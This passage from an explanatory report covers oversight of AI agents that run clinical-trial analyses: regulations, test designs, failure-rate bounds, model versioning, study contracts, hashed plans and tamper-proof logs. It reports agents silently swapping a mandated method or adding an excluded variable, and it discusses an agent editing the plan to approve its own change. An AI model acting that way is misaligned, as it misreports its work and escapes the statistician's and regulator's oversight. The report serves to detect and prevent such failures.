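The FDA had already objected to unexplained settings in an April 2017 warning letter to Divi's Laboratories, an Indian manufacturer. The company's software used a function called "inhibit integration" to ignore parts of the trace during impurity tests. The FDA found no scientific justification for this and warned that it could hide impurities. It objected without requiring proof that anyone had meant to deceive or that a particular batch was bad.

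An agent that reruns a survival model with a different formula is doing something similar, because it changes the processing but not the raw data. By analogy, a laboratory should keep both the first and the last result and be able to justify the difference. The comparison is imperfect because these rules govern manufacturing, and a trial sponsor answers to different ones.

### Where the texts stand in December 2026

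| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ICH E9 and E9(R1) | Trial statistics | Current; adopted in 1998 and 2019 |
| ICH E6(R3) | Conduct of trials | Current; adopted in January 2025 |
| FDA device quality regulation | Device manufacturers | In force in its present form since February 2026 |
| FDA software assurance guidance | Software for making devices and managing quality | Final since September 2025 |
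| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records | In force since 1997 |
| EU GMP Annex 11 | Computerised systems in drug manufacturing | 2011 version in force; revision pending |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | AI in drug manufacturing | Draft |
| FDA guidance on AI credibility | AI that supports decisions on drugs | Draft |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | High-risk AI, including logging | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

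The revised Annex 11 would strengthen the rules on audit trails, system security and oversight of suppliers, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final texts of Annexes 11 and 22 to the European Commission, which would still have to publish them. Pharmaceutical Online described Annex 22 as a consultation draft on 4 November, and PIC/S had not reported the adoption of either annex in its news by 12 November.

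The proposed ban on language models may not be adopted. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban and preferred rules based on risk. EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear from experts about possible safeguards. The workshop's announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, asks how reliably safeguards can prevent or detect fabricated data, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. These questions suggest that the agency had not made up its mind. A manufacturer planning to use an agent in 2027 can't yet know which approach will be adopted.

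The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the credibility guidance as a draft, and no final version appears to have followed. In January 2026, the FDA and EMA released ten shared principles for AI in drug development. The FDA (2026) presented them as a foundation for good practice, so they are not detailed requirements.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. According to Taylor Wessing, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

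### A manufacturer that relied on an AI agent

The FDA has used its existing rules against a company that relied too heavily on AI. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter dated 2 April, describes the inspection of a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The owner told inspectors that the firm had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production records.

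The FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed the documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules. It did not object to the use of AI itself. The firm had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement, which the FDA cited as an example of overreliance on AI.

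The firm had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. The FDA asked it to reply within 15 working days, list the discontinued products and explain how it would verify the quality of those still on sale. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing duties. Earlier warning letters involving AI dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

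The letter is limited evidence of how the FDA would treat a silent method substitution, because the agents wrote documents rather than analysing data. The firm also had more basic problems, including insects in the building and drugs released without tests for microbes. Still, the FDA needed no special AI rule to act. It relied on a long-standing regulation that makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. The same reasoning seems to apply to an analysis script that nobody has checked.

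### Who is responsible when the agent changes the method

The organisation that uses the agent is responsible for the change, and none of these rules lets it pass its duties to software. Blaming the agent did not help the owner in Michigan. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Won’t Get Fooled Again*, a law firm's reading of the letter, concludes that companies can't rely on AI agents to identify the rules that apply to them.

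Under E6(R3), a trial's sponsor can hire others to do the work but keeps ultimate responsibility for it. US rules also allow a sponsor to transfer specific obligations in writing to a contract research organisation, which then faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails to meet them. An AI company that merely sells access to a model has not taken on such obligations. Within the trial team, ICH's E9 guideline expects a qualified and experienced statistician to be responsible for the statistical work, and handing the programming to an AI agent does not change that.

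The manufacturer is responsible for a drug or device on the market. The FDA reminded the Michigan firm that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. The situation is different when a hospital recalculates a device's measurements with its own agent, because the manufacturer did not supply or validate the agent's code.

The AI supplier can still be at fault, for example if it updates its model halfway through a trial and the new version handles missing data differently. The sponsor may be able to claim compensation under its contract, but it still has to explain the result to the regulator. The European Commission's Annex 11 requires manufacturers to have formal agreements that set out their suppliers' responsibilities. It is less clear how a customer can track changes to a model that runs on someone else's servers, and EMA put a version of this question to the experts at its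 workshop.

A statistician's responsibility includes arranging a check that can find faults the report doesn't show. One eye run split the follow-up incorrectly, and the researchers judged that nobody could have seen this fault in the report. A statistician who receives only the finished report can't check for such faults, so the sponsor has to provide the code, the logs and the time to examine them.

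## Testing an agent against known answers before use

Before giving an agent clinical trial data, a hospital or sponsor can test it on an analysis that a statistician has already done. Matching final numbers don't show that the agent used the required method. In the eye study, one run matched the reference hazard ratio even though its model probably included the injection count, which the plan excluded. To check the method, testers need the agent's code and data on which the wrong method gives a visibly different result.

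### A dataset with a reference analysis

Testing usually starts with a finished study that has a trusted script. The statistician gives the agent the data and the analysis plan, blocks its access to the script and results, and then compares its patient selection, row count, formula and estimates with those of the original study.

An unpublished study makes a better test than a published one, because a model may be able to recall published results, as the model in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* could. An agent might adjust its code until it produced the number it recalled, and the test would then measure recall. Wu and colleagues recommend unpublished data for future tests.

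The test data also have to produce different estimates under the required method and the likely wrong ones. The statistician can check this beforehand by making the mistakes on purpose, for example by adding the excluded variable, dropping incomplete rows or changing "at least" to "more than". If a mistake gives the same estimate as the reference, comparing estimates won't detect it, and someone has to look for it in the code. Simulated data make this easier because the statistician can decide how much the excluded variable matters. Real data contain duplicate visits and impossible dates that a simulation may lack, so both are worth using.

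### Records on the boundary

A real dataset may contain nobody exactly at an eligibility limit, so a wrong inequality can pass the test and cause errors later. The tester can catch it by adding invented patients. If a plan includes people aged 65 or older, three invented patients aged 64, 65 and 66 are enough, provided they easily meet every other criterion. The correct rule selects two of them, while "older than 65" selects only one. Ten numerical criteria need 30 such records, and each wrongly selected or missing record shows which rule is wrong.

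If the real data contain birth dates, the invented records should too. Code often calculates age by dividing the days since birth by 365.25. A 65th birthday can fall 23,741 days after birth, which gives an age of 64.9993. The code would then exclude that patient even if it correctly tests for age ≥ 65.

Wu and colleagues list omissions involving a follow-up time of zero among the agent's errors, so a test dataset should include a few patients who have the event on the day of entry.

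### Plans with explicit exclusions

Testers can best check whether an agent follows an exclusion by giving it two analysis plans that differ in one sentence. The first plan excludes the injection count from the model, and the second requires it. The agent passes only if its formula matches the plan in both cases. With the first plan alone, an agent that never includes the count would pass even if it ignored the instruction.

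The tester can also move the exclusion to a footnote or a later amendment, since real plans put important details in both places. Wu and colleagues advise authors to give a reason for each exclusion. That advice looks weak, because their own plan gave a reason and the agent still included the count. They have better evidence for their other suggestion, checking the formula line by line.

### Breaking something on purpose

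In a forced-failure test, the tester removes something the required method needs, such as the software package that the plan names, and blocks the agent from downloading it. A control run with the package in place shows what the agent does otherwise. The tester should decide the scoring in advance:

- The agent passes if it stops and asks, or proposes an alternative without running it as the main analysis.
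- It fails if it swaps the method and discloses the change, though the reader at least has a warning.
- A silent swap is the worst result.

The agent needs a way to send questions, and the tester should sometimes delay answering. Otherwise the test doesn't show what the agent does when the statistician is away.

A subtler test gives the agent data on which the planned model can't converge. If nobody in the treated group of a simulated trial has an event, the Cox model's treatment coefficient goes towards minus infinity, and the software gives a warning or a very large standard error. Penalised regression, which pulls extreme coefficients towards zero, would give a finite estimate, but it is not the planned method.

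No forced-failure test on clinical data appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from two unplanned cases. The eye run crashed and its rerun was not reported, and the cancer-registry agent approximated missing software. Neither case shows how often agents respond to failures this way.

### Changing the input in a known way

When nobody knows the right answer, a statistician can still test an agent by changing the data and checking whether the answer changes as expected. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies it to AI systems that process documents, where a new file format should not substantially change the output. The table applies the same idea to clinical and movement data.

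| Change to the input | Correct change in the result | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows | None | The code takes each patient's first row as the baseline without sorting by date |
| Convert vision from single letters to steps of five | The hazard ratio rises to its fifth power | A cut-off is still in the old unit |
| Swap the two treatment labels | The treatment hazard ratio becomes 1 divided by its old value | The code identifies the groups by position instead of by label |
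| Scramble the injection counts among the eyes | None, if the plan doesn't use them | The count is in the model |
| Rotate the laboratory's coordinates by 90° | Joint angles stay the same | The code assumes that patients walk along one axis |

Scrambling an excluded column is especially useful because it could have exposed the main error in the eye study without any reference analysis. If the hazard ratio changes by more than rounding error, the column is affecting the result. This may happen even if the column isn't in the formula, for instance if the code drops every row with a missing count, which would also breach the plan.

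The tester should run the original and the changed data through the same saved script. If the agent writes a new script each time, a difference in the results may come from the script rather than the data. Runs with new scripts are still worth doing to test the agent's consistency.

This comparison misses errors that affect both versions equally. Code that wrongly requires patients to be older than 65 selects the same wrong patients before and after a shuffle, so the boundary records are still necessary. Including a change that should alter the result, such as a different outcome for some patients, also helps catch a script that ignores its input. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses this kind of control, with seven changes that preserve a problem's meaning and one that alters it.

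False alarms are common when the input is ordinary language. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models. Of the 937 apparent failures the researchers checked by hand, about 62% were real. False alarms should be rarer with numerical data, because converting letters to steps of five is exact, while a paraphrase can accidentally change a sentence's meaning.

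### Wu and colleagues' framework on a small plan

Wu and colleagues propose a minimum evaluation framework with seven parts, meant for any new agent or model version. Suppose a plan for a trial of a blood-pressure drug says:

*Include every randomised patient aged 65 or older. Compare time to first stroke using a Cox model in R. Adjust for starting blood pressure in steps of 10 mmHg. Do not adjust for blood pressure measured later.*

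| Part of the framework | Check for this plan | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | Run the plan on an earlier trial that a statistician has analysed | A treatment effect that differs from the trusted one |
| Separate stages | Score the restated plan, the code, the results and the summary separately | A correct restatement followed by code that departs from it |
| Three levels of instruction | Give the agent only the data, then the aim, then the full plan | Errors that the full plan fixes, and new ones that appear with it |
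| Review of the code's structure | Read the formula, the age rule and the row count | "Older than 65", or several overlapping rows per patient |
| Comparison of plan and code | Match each sentence of the plan to a line of code | Later blood pressure in the model |
| Clinician's review | Ask whether the direction and size of each effect make sense | A claim that high blood pressure prevents strokes |
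| List of past errors | Turn each fault into a check for the next version | The return of the age error after an update |

The two kinds of code review overlap, but the one that compares the code with the plan matters more when a method is mandated. The three levels of instruction matter least if the agent will only receive finished plans. The framework doesn't include forced failures or input changes, and it doesn't set a pass mark or a number of runs. The eye study's three runs per set-up were enough to find faults but far too few to rule them out.

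### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent replaces the method in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
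|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. Rewriting the prompt after each failure and starting again from zero makes a false pass more likely. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing any one series of 299 runs. Over ten full series, each with a new prompt that leaves the rate unchanged, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%.

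The bound covers only failures that the checks can detect. If the checks miss half of all substitutions, 299 clean runs show that the substitution rate is below about 2%, rather than 1%.

Checking an agent's analyses may cost more than running them. At the $1.68 per analysis reported for the immigration experiment, 299 runs would cost about $500, although clinical analyses may well cost more. Reading 299 scripts would take a statistician weeks, so most of the comparison has to be automatic.

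The formula also assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one prompt are not independent evidence about other plans, because an agent might always get one plan right and always get another wrong. All six unguided Chat and Code runs in the eye study made the same boundary error, so the last five added little information about what the agent would do with different data.

A rough correction uses ρ, the correlation between failures in runs of the same plan. With N runs in total and m runs per plan, the number of independent runs they are worth is about

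N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty plans with ten runs each make 300 runs. If ρ is 0.5, these are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. If all the runs of a plan succeed or fail together, the 300 runs are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is about 10%. Nobody knows ρ for clinical plans, so it is safest to use many different plans and few repeats.

The test plans should resemble the organisation's real work. A set full of boundary cases and broken packages is good for finding faults, but its failure rate is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail on routine plans, so routine plans need a separate score. If the agent will run a particular plan only once, checking that one analysis is more useful than doing 299 test runs beforehand.

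### When the product changes

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, software and settings, any of which can change without the hospital doing anything. The examples here come from Anthropic, whose agent Wu and colleagues tested. Other suppliers' rules may differ.

A Claude model's full name identifies a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. However, it can change the surrounding system, including the safety classifiers and sampling logic, and this occasionally changes behaviour slightly.

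Short model names are less stable. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, "sonnet" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, means Sonnet 5.5 through Anthropic's own service but Sonnet 4.5 through Amazon Bedrock, so a hospital could test one version and use the other. A saved model selection can also change. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic began changing saved selections of Fable 5.1 to the short name "fable", which by then referred to Fable 5.2.

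A changed default can matter even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made its agents work worse for some users:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort in Claude Code was medium instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
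- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less hurt the quality of its code.

All three affected Sonnet 4.6, the model in the eye study. Wu and colleagues ran their tests between 27 February and 4 July, so some Code and Cowork runs may have used a different set-up from others. It is unclear which runs these were or whether the difference affected the results.

The idle-session bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests, so a hospital should not expect to notice every such change. The hospital would need about 1,800 runs before the change and 1,800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an agent's success rate from 90% to 87%.

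### When another model answers

Part of an analysis can also run on a model that nobody tested. Anthropic's newer models have safety classifiers that block some requests, and a less capable model then answers by default in the company's apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that this happens with many requests about virology, toxicology and drug design, and that text in a file can trigger it. The company does not currently recommend the Fable models for professional drug development. Opus 5.5 has similar biology classifiers but still handles everyday health questions, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A toxicology dataset might therefore trigger a switch, though an ordinary survival analysis probably won't.

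When the apps switch models, they show a notice, label the answer with the model's name and stay on the new model for the rest of the conversation. Users can turn switching off, and the conversation then pauses instead. But until a change on 4 November, helper agents in Claude Code could switch models even if the user had asked to decide each time.

For organisations that connect their own software to Claude, switching to a second model is off unless they set it up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that, after one switch, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. Those replies name the model that answered but lack the usual marker of a switch, so the organisation should record the model's name for every reply and not only search the log for switch markers.

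If switching is off, a blocked request ends in a refusal, which can distort test results. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the documentation for a British government testing tool, notes that a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a real failure at the task. The tool can be set to report refusals as errors instead.

A log of model names would not reveal a hidden restriction on a model's performance. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, then apologised and made the restriction visible. The restriction is unlikely to have affected clinical statistics.

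A hospital can record the model's full name, software version, effort level, standing instructions, installed packages and switching settings, and retest when any of them changes. The retest can begin with every case that an earlier version got wrong. After that, 59 runs on different plans without a failure would show a failure rate below 5%, but showing a rate below 1% would take 299. Running a few tasks with known answers before each day's work would catch only large changes, since ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

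Fixing the model version works only while the supplier offers that version. On 13 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would retire its Sonnet 3.5 models on 22 October, ten weeks later (*Model deprecations*). A three-year trial could outlast several versions. The sponsor would have to either test each replacement or have the agent write the analysis script early and lock it, since a saved script runs without the model that wrote it.

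## Binding the executed analysis to the approved plan

A locked script gives the same answer every time, even if it contains the wrong formula. One guided run in the eye study produced a hazard ratio of 1.219 for starting vision instead of 1.434. If the researchers had archived that run's code, data and software versions, anyone could reproduce the 1.219, but the analysis would still depart from the plan.

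### Reproducing an analysis and following a plan

Claude Science is a desktop program from Anthropic in which Claude runs scientific analyses. According to *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), each figure comes with the exact code and environment that produced it, a plain-language description and the full message history. A statistician could use these to identify the model Claude fitted and to fit it again. To check whether it was the required model, the statistician would also need to compare it with the analysis plan.

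Other tools have the same gap. *Reproducibility*, the manual for deriva-ml, a program that records data-analysis runs, explains that the program's records of code, data and software answer "what code and data produced this result?" and "can I reproduce it?", neither of which covers whether anyone approved the method.

Claude Science partly checks this. As Anthropic's *The reviewer* explains, a built-in reviewer compares Claude's claims with the record of what ran and can flag a step of "the approved plan" that Claude didn't complete. That is presumably the plan the user approved during the session, so the reviewer could miss an exclusion that was in the trial's SAP if Claude left it out of the plan. Users can add their own checks, so a statistician could tell the reviewer to look for the excluded variable. Anthropic also states in its *Claude Science* documentation that the product isn't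 intended for clinical or diagnostic use.

### What a study contract contains

Eitan Waks and Ben Glocker of Imperial College London propose a stricter arrangement in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*. Before any analysis runs, a person approves a "study contract", a structured file that software can compare with what the agent does. The contract has eight parts, shown here for the earlier example of the blood-pressure trial.

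| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Question, and how far the claim may reach | Does the drug delay a first stroke in people aged 65 or older? |
| Data | The trial database as exported on a stated date |
| Groups compared | Drug and control |
| Measures and decision rules | Cox model adjusted for starting blood pressure, tested at the 5% level |
| Expected runs | One main analysis and four sensitivity analyses |
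| Evidence required for each claim | Saved formula, patient count and full model output |
| Approval | Version 1.0, approved by the trial statistician |
| Changes the agent may make alone | Number of processor cores, but not the missing-data rule |

The last part is harder to write than it looks because, as Waks and Glocker point out, a setting's name does not show whether it is scientific or merely technical. In machine learning, for instance, the number of examples processed at once may seem to affect only speed but can change the result. The option for handling tied events in a Cox model might look equally harmless. The contract therefore has to specify which settings the agent may change.

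Software links the contract to the analysis with hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single character changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. Waks and Glocker's system records hashes of the approved plan and of the compiler, the program that turns the plan into runnable jobs. If either changes after approval, the approval lapses. Other hashes link the compiled jobs to the plan and the recorded observations to the jobs.

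The chain of hashes can be intact even when the code doesn't do what the plan says. If the compiler turns "65 or older" into "older than 65", every hash still matches, because nobody has altered either file since approval. The observations must also reach the log by a route that the agent can't alter. Otherwise, the log could contain false observations and the hashes would still match.

An experiment with office tasks suggests that checks can miss errors made when a request is translated into machine-readable requirements. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a small language model, Qwen3-8B, turned each request into a list of requirements that code could check. Software signed the list and checked the final decision against it. In 48 tasks where nothing interfered, seven decisions passed the check but broke a requirement of the original request. None did when the researchers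 supplied a correct list. A clinical team could reduce this risk by having a statistician compare the machine-readable plan with the statistical analysis plan before anyone signs it.

### Missing runs and extra runs

The list of expected runs helps keep failed jobs from going unnoticed. Waks and Glocker describe a study with 24 planned jobs, of which 20 succeed. Someone who reads only the 20 results may find them entirely consistent. The system therefore has to account for all 24 jobs, including the failures, and count a retry as another attempt at the same job.

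In a clinical trial, the missing jobs may be the most informative. Suppose an agent fits a Cox model for each of 24 hospitals, and four models fail to converge because no treated patient there had a stroke. An average over the other 20 leaves out the hospitals where the drug looked best. The plan still needs a rule for handling such failures, because the list doesn't provide one.

The list can also reveal extra runs, because a model that the plan doesn't call for won't be on it. This works only if the log captures every run.

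### Why the agent can't approve its own changes

If an agent added the injection count to the formula and then edited the plan to allow it, the analysis would pass every later comparison with the plan. Under Waks and Glocker's design, the agent may draft a change, but a person must approve it through a separate channel that verifies their identity. Waiving a requirement, permitting the use of data and releasing a report need the same approval.

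A "yes" typed in the chat doesn't count as approval, because a busy statistician who writes "looks fine, carry on" may have read only the latest message. A separate form that shows the old and new formulas side by side makes it clearer what the statistician is approving. The agent must not have access to the statistician's account, since it could then approve the change itself.

Waks and Glocker tested their prototype with 14 unauthorised actions. It blocked 11, and the test never reached the other three. Among other important gaps, the prototype doesn't yet carry an approved revision through to the compiled jobs automatically or, in ordinary use, prevent a report from being released without approval. Waks and Glocker make no clinical claims for it.

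### The same report under two plans

Two trials could produce identical reports, each with a hazard ratio adjusted for the number of injections, even though one trial's plan required that adjustment and the other's excluded it. A reviewer who sees only the reports could not tell which one complied with its plan.

Waks and Glocker make this argument with a missing file that one contract requires and another treats as optional. Any fixed rule that looks only at the output must give the same verdict in both cases. Deciding at random doesn't help either. If a reviewer accepts such a report with probability q, the chance of wrongly accepting it when the file is required is q, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it when the file is optional is 1 − q. The two error rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. A more capable AI reviewer would face the same limit, and the sensible response would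 be to decline to judge.

The argument applies only when the report contains no sign of the problem. If a report claims a drug works in children but lists only adult patients, a careful reader can see the contradiction without the plan.

Waks and Glocker illustrated the difference with eight machine-learning studies, each in an intact and an altered version. A rule-based checker with the approved contracts caught all eight alterations and rejected no intact studies. Eighteen AI judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic assessed the same studies without the contracts. In 144 assessments of altered studies, they flagged the study 104 times, declined to decide 32 times, failed to return a usable answer 8 times, and never declared the study sound.

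| Alteration | Judges that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Executed set-up differed from the approved one | 18 |
| Compared groups received unequal treatment in the experiment | 17 |
| Claim went beyond the evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to rebuild the study were missing | 17 |
| Content of the runs had changed | 16 |
| A file's hash did not match its recorded hash | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split | 2 |
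| A required results file was missing | 1 |

The judges did well when the files contradicted one another. Some files still contained hashes from the approval, which probably made the first alteration easy to spot. The judges did badly when something was missing, because they didn't know that the contract required it.

The checker's perfect score doesn't show that rules are better than AI judges. The checker had the contract and, for each altered study, applied the specific rule for that alteration. The judges had to look for any kind of fault and were told to abstain if they lacked information. Waks and Glocker also wrote both the studies and the alterations. They acknowledge all this and propose a comparison in which the checker and the judges get the same information, but they have not yet run it.

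Chen and colleagues gave a rule-based checker and an AI checker the same information, though on office tasks. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the rule-based checker caught 48 (79%) and the AI checker caught 36 (59%). The rule-based checker also raised fewer false alarms. The AI checker was the same small model that had done the tasks, so a stronger model might well have matched the rule-based checker.

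### A log record for one analysis

A useful log lets a reader compare what ran with what the plan required, ideally without reading every line of code. The table shows an invented record of a compliant analysis of the first outcome in the eye study, as if the plan had been approved for a trial.

| Field | Entry | Substitution it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan version and hash | SAP 1.2, 7c1e… | The agent used version 1.1, which still allowed the injection count |
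| Data hash | 93ab…, before and after the run | The agent analysed an edited copy |
| Code hash, with the script saved | e05d… | The script attached to the report is not the one that ran |
| Formula as run | Starting vision, age, drug and the other planned variables | The injection count is in the model |
| Eyes and rows analysed | 5,978 eyes, 35,949 rows | The agent dropped eyes or split their follow-up differently |
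| Software versions | R 4.5.1, with every package listed | The agent used Python, or an update changed a default |
| AI model version | Full name for every reply | An untested model wrote part of the code |
| Errors | None | A repair after a crash changed the method |
| Retries | One expected run, one attempt | The agent tried several analyses and reported one |
| Deviations | None declared | The agent disclosed a change that nobody has approved |
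| Approver | Name, date and time, separate sign-in | The agent approved its own change |

The formula and the counts are easy to leave out of such a record, but they would have revealed the most. A code hash alone would not have revealed the injection count, because there was no approved script to compare it with. But if a statistician approves the script before unblinding, for example after testing it on made-up data, a matching hash shows that the approved code ran.

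In the eye run that switched to Python, the entries for programming language, number of eyes (5,809) and number of rows (83,088) would have looked wrong, but the deviations field would probably still have read "none". A silent substitution would typically show this pattern of no declared deviation and a mismatch elsewhere in the record. In a new trial, a statistician would have to work out the expected counts independently.

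A hash mismatch is only a reason to look more closely. Saving a spreadsheet in another format changes its hash even if every value stays the same, and adding a comment to a script changes the script's hash too.

### Who writes the log

Rules on electronic records already require audit trails for much of this work, but a log that the agent can edit is weak evidence of what the agent did. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose surrounding software records each action, the model in use, and the hashes of the files read and written. The software only appends to the log, and the agent has no tool for writing to it.

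Each link between an action and a file also carries a label. "Observed" means the software recorded the link directly, "inferred" means another action could have caused the change, and "declared" means the only evidence is the model's own statement. A clinical log could use the same labels. The deviations field would be "declared" because it depends on what the agent reports. The formula can be "observed" because R stores it in the fitted model, where the logging software can read it.

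Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their log. It doesn't yet record software versions, so it wouldn't show a switch to a package with different defaults. It stores a shortened version of any input longer than 4 KB, a limit that many analysis scripts would exceed, and it doesn't hash files above 512 MB, which would leave out some videos from a movement laboratory. A script that the agent has overwritten also can't be recovered from its hash, so the sponsor needs to keep copies of the files.

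The log should also cover decisions and corrections made by AI. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the exact input the model received and the rule behind its decision. After a crash, that input would include the error message the agent was responding to. *When an AI agent runs the analysis, who signs the record?*, from Kivo, which sells compliance software, adds that a correction made by a reviewer agent needs an entry even if no person saw the error. That seems right, because such a correction can itself replace the required method.

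Some of the evidence for checking logs is weaker than it looks. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers planted faults in 50 runs where an agent extracted values from datasheets. Checking the final values caught none of the faults, while applying rules to the action log caught all 50. But the researchers had created the faults by removing the tools whose use the rules checked, so the result shows only that such rules work when someone knows which step to look for.

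Time stamps need to be verifiable by someone outside the team. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of language models, was hashed, but the time was recorded only in a private repository. A reader can check that a copy of the plan is unchanged but has to trust the researchers about when they wrote it. A sponsor can avoid this problem by sending the plan's hash to a regulator or a time-stamping service before unblinding.

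### Locked tools

The agent has fewer chances to change the method if it doesn't write the statistical code. OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, uses Strategus to run studies at many hospitals. A single file specifies the study's methods, and each hospital runs it with standard modules (Sena, 2024, *Introduction to Strategus*). Reviewers can read this file without access to patient data and compare it with earlier versions (OHDSI JHU, *Strategus*, training slides).

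An agent could draft the specification and leave the calculation to the modules. It could still list the wrong variable, but the mistake would be in a structured settings file rather than in hundreds of lines of new code. But the modules cover only the methods someone has built into them, so a trial with an unusual endpoint might have to wait for someone to build and validate a new module.

Keeping the software fixed is also difficult. Strategus studies use a lock file that lists the version of each package. OHDSI (2022) warned that such a file preserves the R packages but not R itself. A container, which packages the whole computing environment, solves that problem, but some hospitals in the network were not allowed to use one.

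Fixed code can also make substitutions. *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (2026) describes a system for combining clinical trials in which a language model extracts information from text and ordinary code does all the statistics. If an extracted value fails a format check, the system may use a default instead. This could be reasonable for a missing label but not for a missing age, so the log should record every use of a default.

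The tool also has to be the only way to produce the result. Even a tool as helpful as the validated one in the gait test is no safeguard if the agent can bypass it with its own code. A sponsor can set up the results table to accept values only from the locked tool.

### Stopping and asking

Unlike an instruction to stop and ask, a check in the code does not depend on the agent remembering it. For *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a study of AI models, the researcher saved the analysis plan with its hash, and the main program runs only if the plan is final and the hash matches. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of language models, the final analysis ran only after the researchers had accounted for every planned unit.

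A hash check wouldn't notice a model that fails to converge. For a clinical analysis, the program could also stop if:

- the formula contains a variable that isn't on the approved list;
- the number of patients differs from the statistician's count;
- a required package is missing;
- the statistical software gives a warning.

The last condition will cause the most unnecessary stops because many warnings are harmless. A statistician can list known harmless warnings in advance, but might include one that matters.

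Stopping prevents some wrong results without producing more correct ones. In the 48 undisturbed tasks from Chen and colleagues' experiment, the small model made 27 decisions that broke a requirement when nothing checked its work. With the signed list and the check, it made seven, but the system refused to act in 19 tasks. The model made 21 correct decisions either way. Two larger models did slightly worse with the signed list than with an unchecked one (four violations against one, and six against three, in 36 tasks each). These numbers are too small to show that the check did harm, but they are a reason to test a stopping rule before relying on it.

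### A route for approved amendments

If the only choices are to follow a faulty plan or to stop, people will look for ways around the controls. An amendment route lets them change the plan openly. When the statistician approves a change through the separate channel, the plan gets a new version with its own hash, and the agent reruns the analysis under that version. The old plan and any earlier results stay in the record.

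The record should show what people knew when they made each change. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages in AI-written code, does this with a log of 20 deviations from the plan, each with a date and a reason. Thirteen came before the first live check of the data, six came after that check but before anyone had seen results for the groups being compared, and one came after the analysis. A trial could sort its amendments the same way, using the date of unblinding.

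Amendments also take time and can introduce new errors. In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested an agent system from the Mayo Clinic that uses hospital records to select patients for studies. The system uses contracts to carry accepted decisions, such as which date counts as the start of treatment, from one stage to the next. In each of 192 attempts on synthetic databases, the agent selected patients, then revised the selection after receiving a clarification of one requirement. The revisions corrected all 19 selections that had been wrong but introduced errors into 11 of the 173 that had been right.

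The system also draws on a shared library of procedures for using the hospital's data. In the more complex databases, 95% of revised selections were right when the software supplied the relevant procedure at each stage, compared with 60% when the agent had to search the same library itself. Both set-ups used contracts, so the difference doesn't measure what the contracts contributed. Because the library is shared, one outdated procedure could affect several studies. Li and colleagues suggest rechecking the procedures whenever the database changes.

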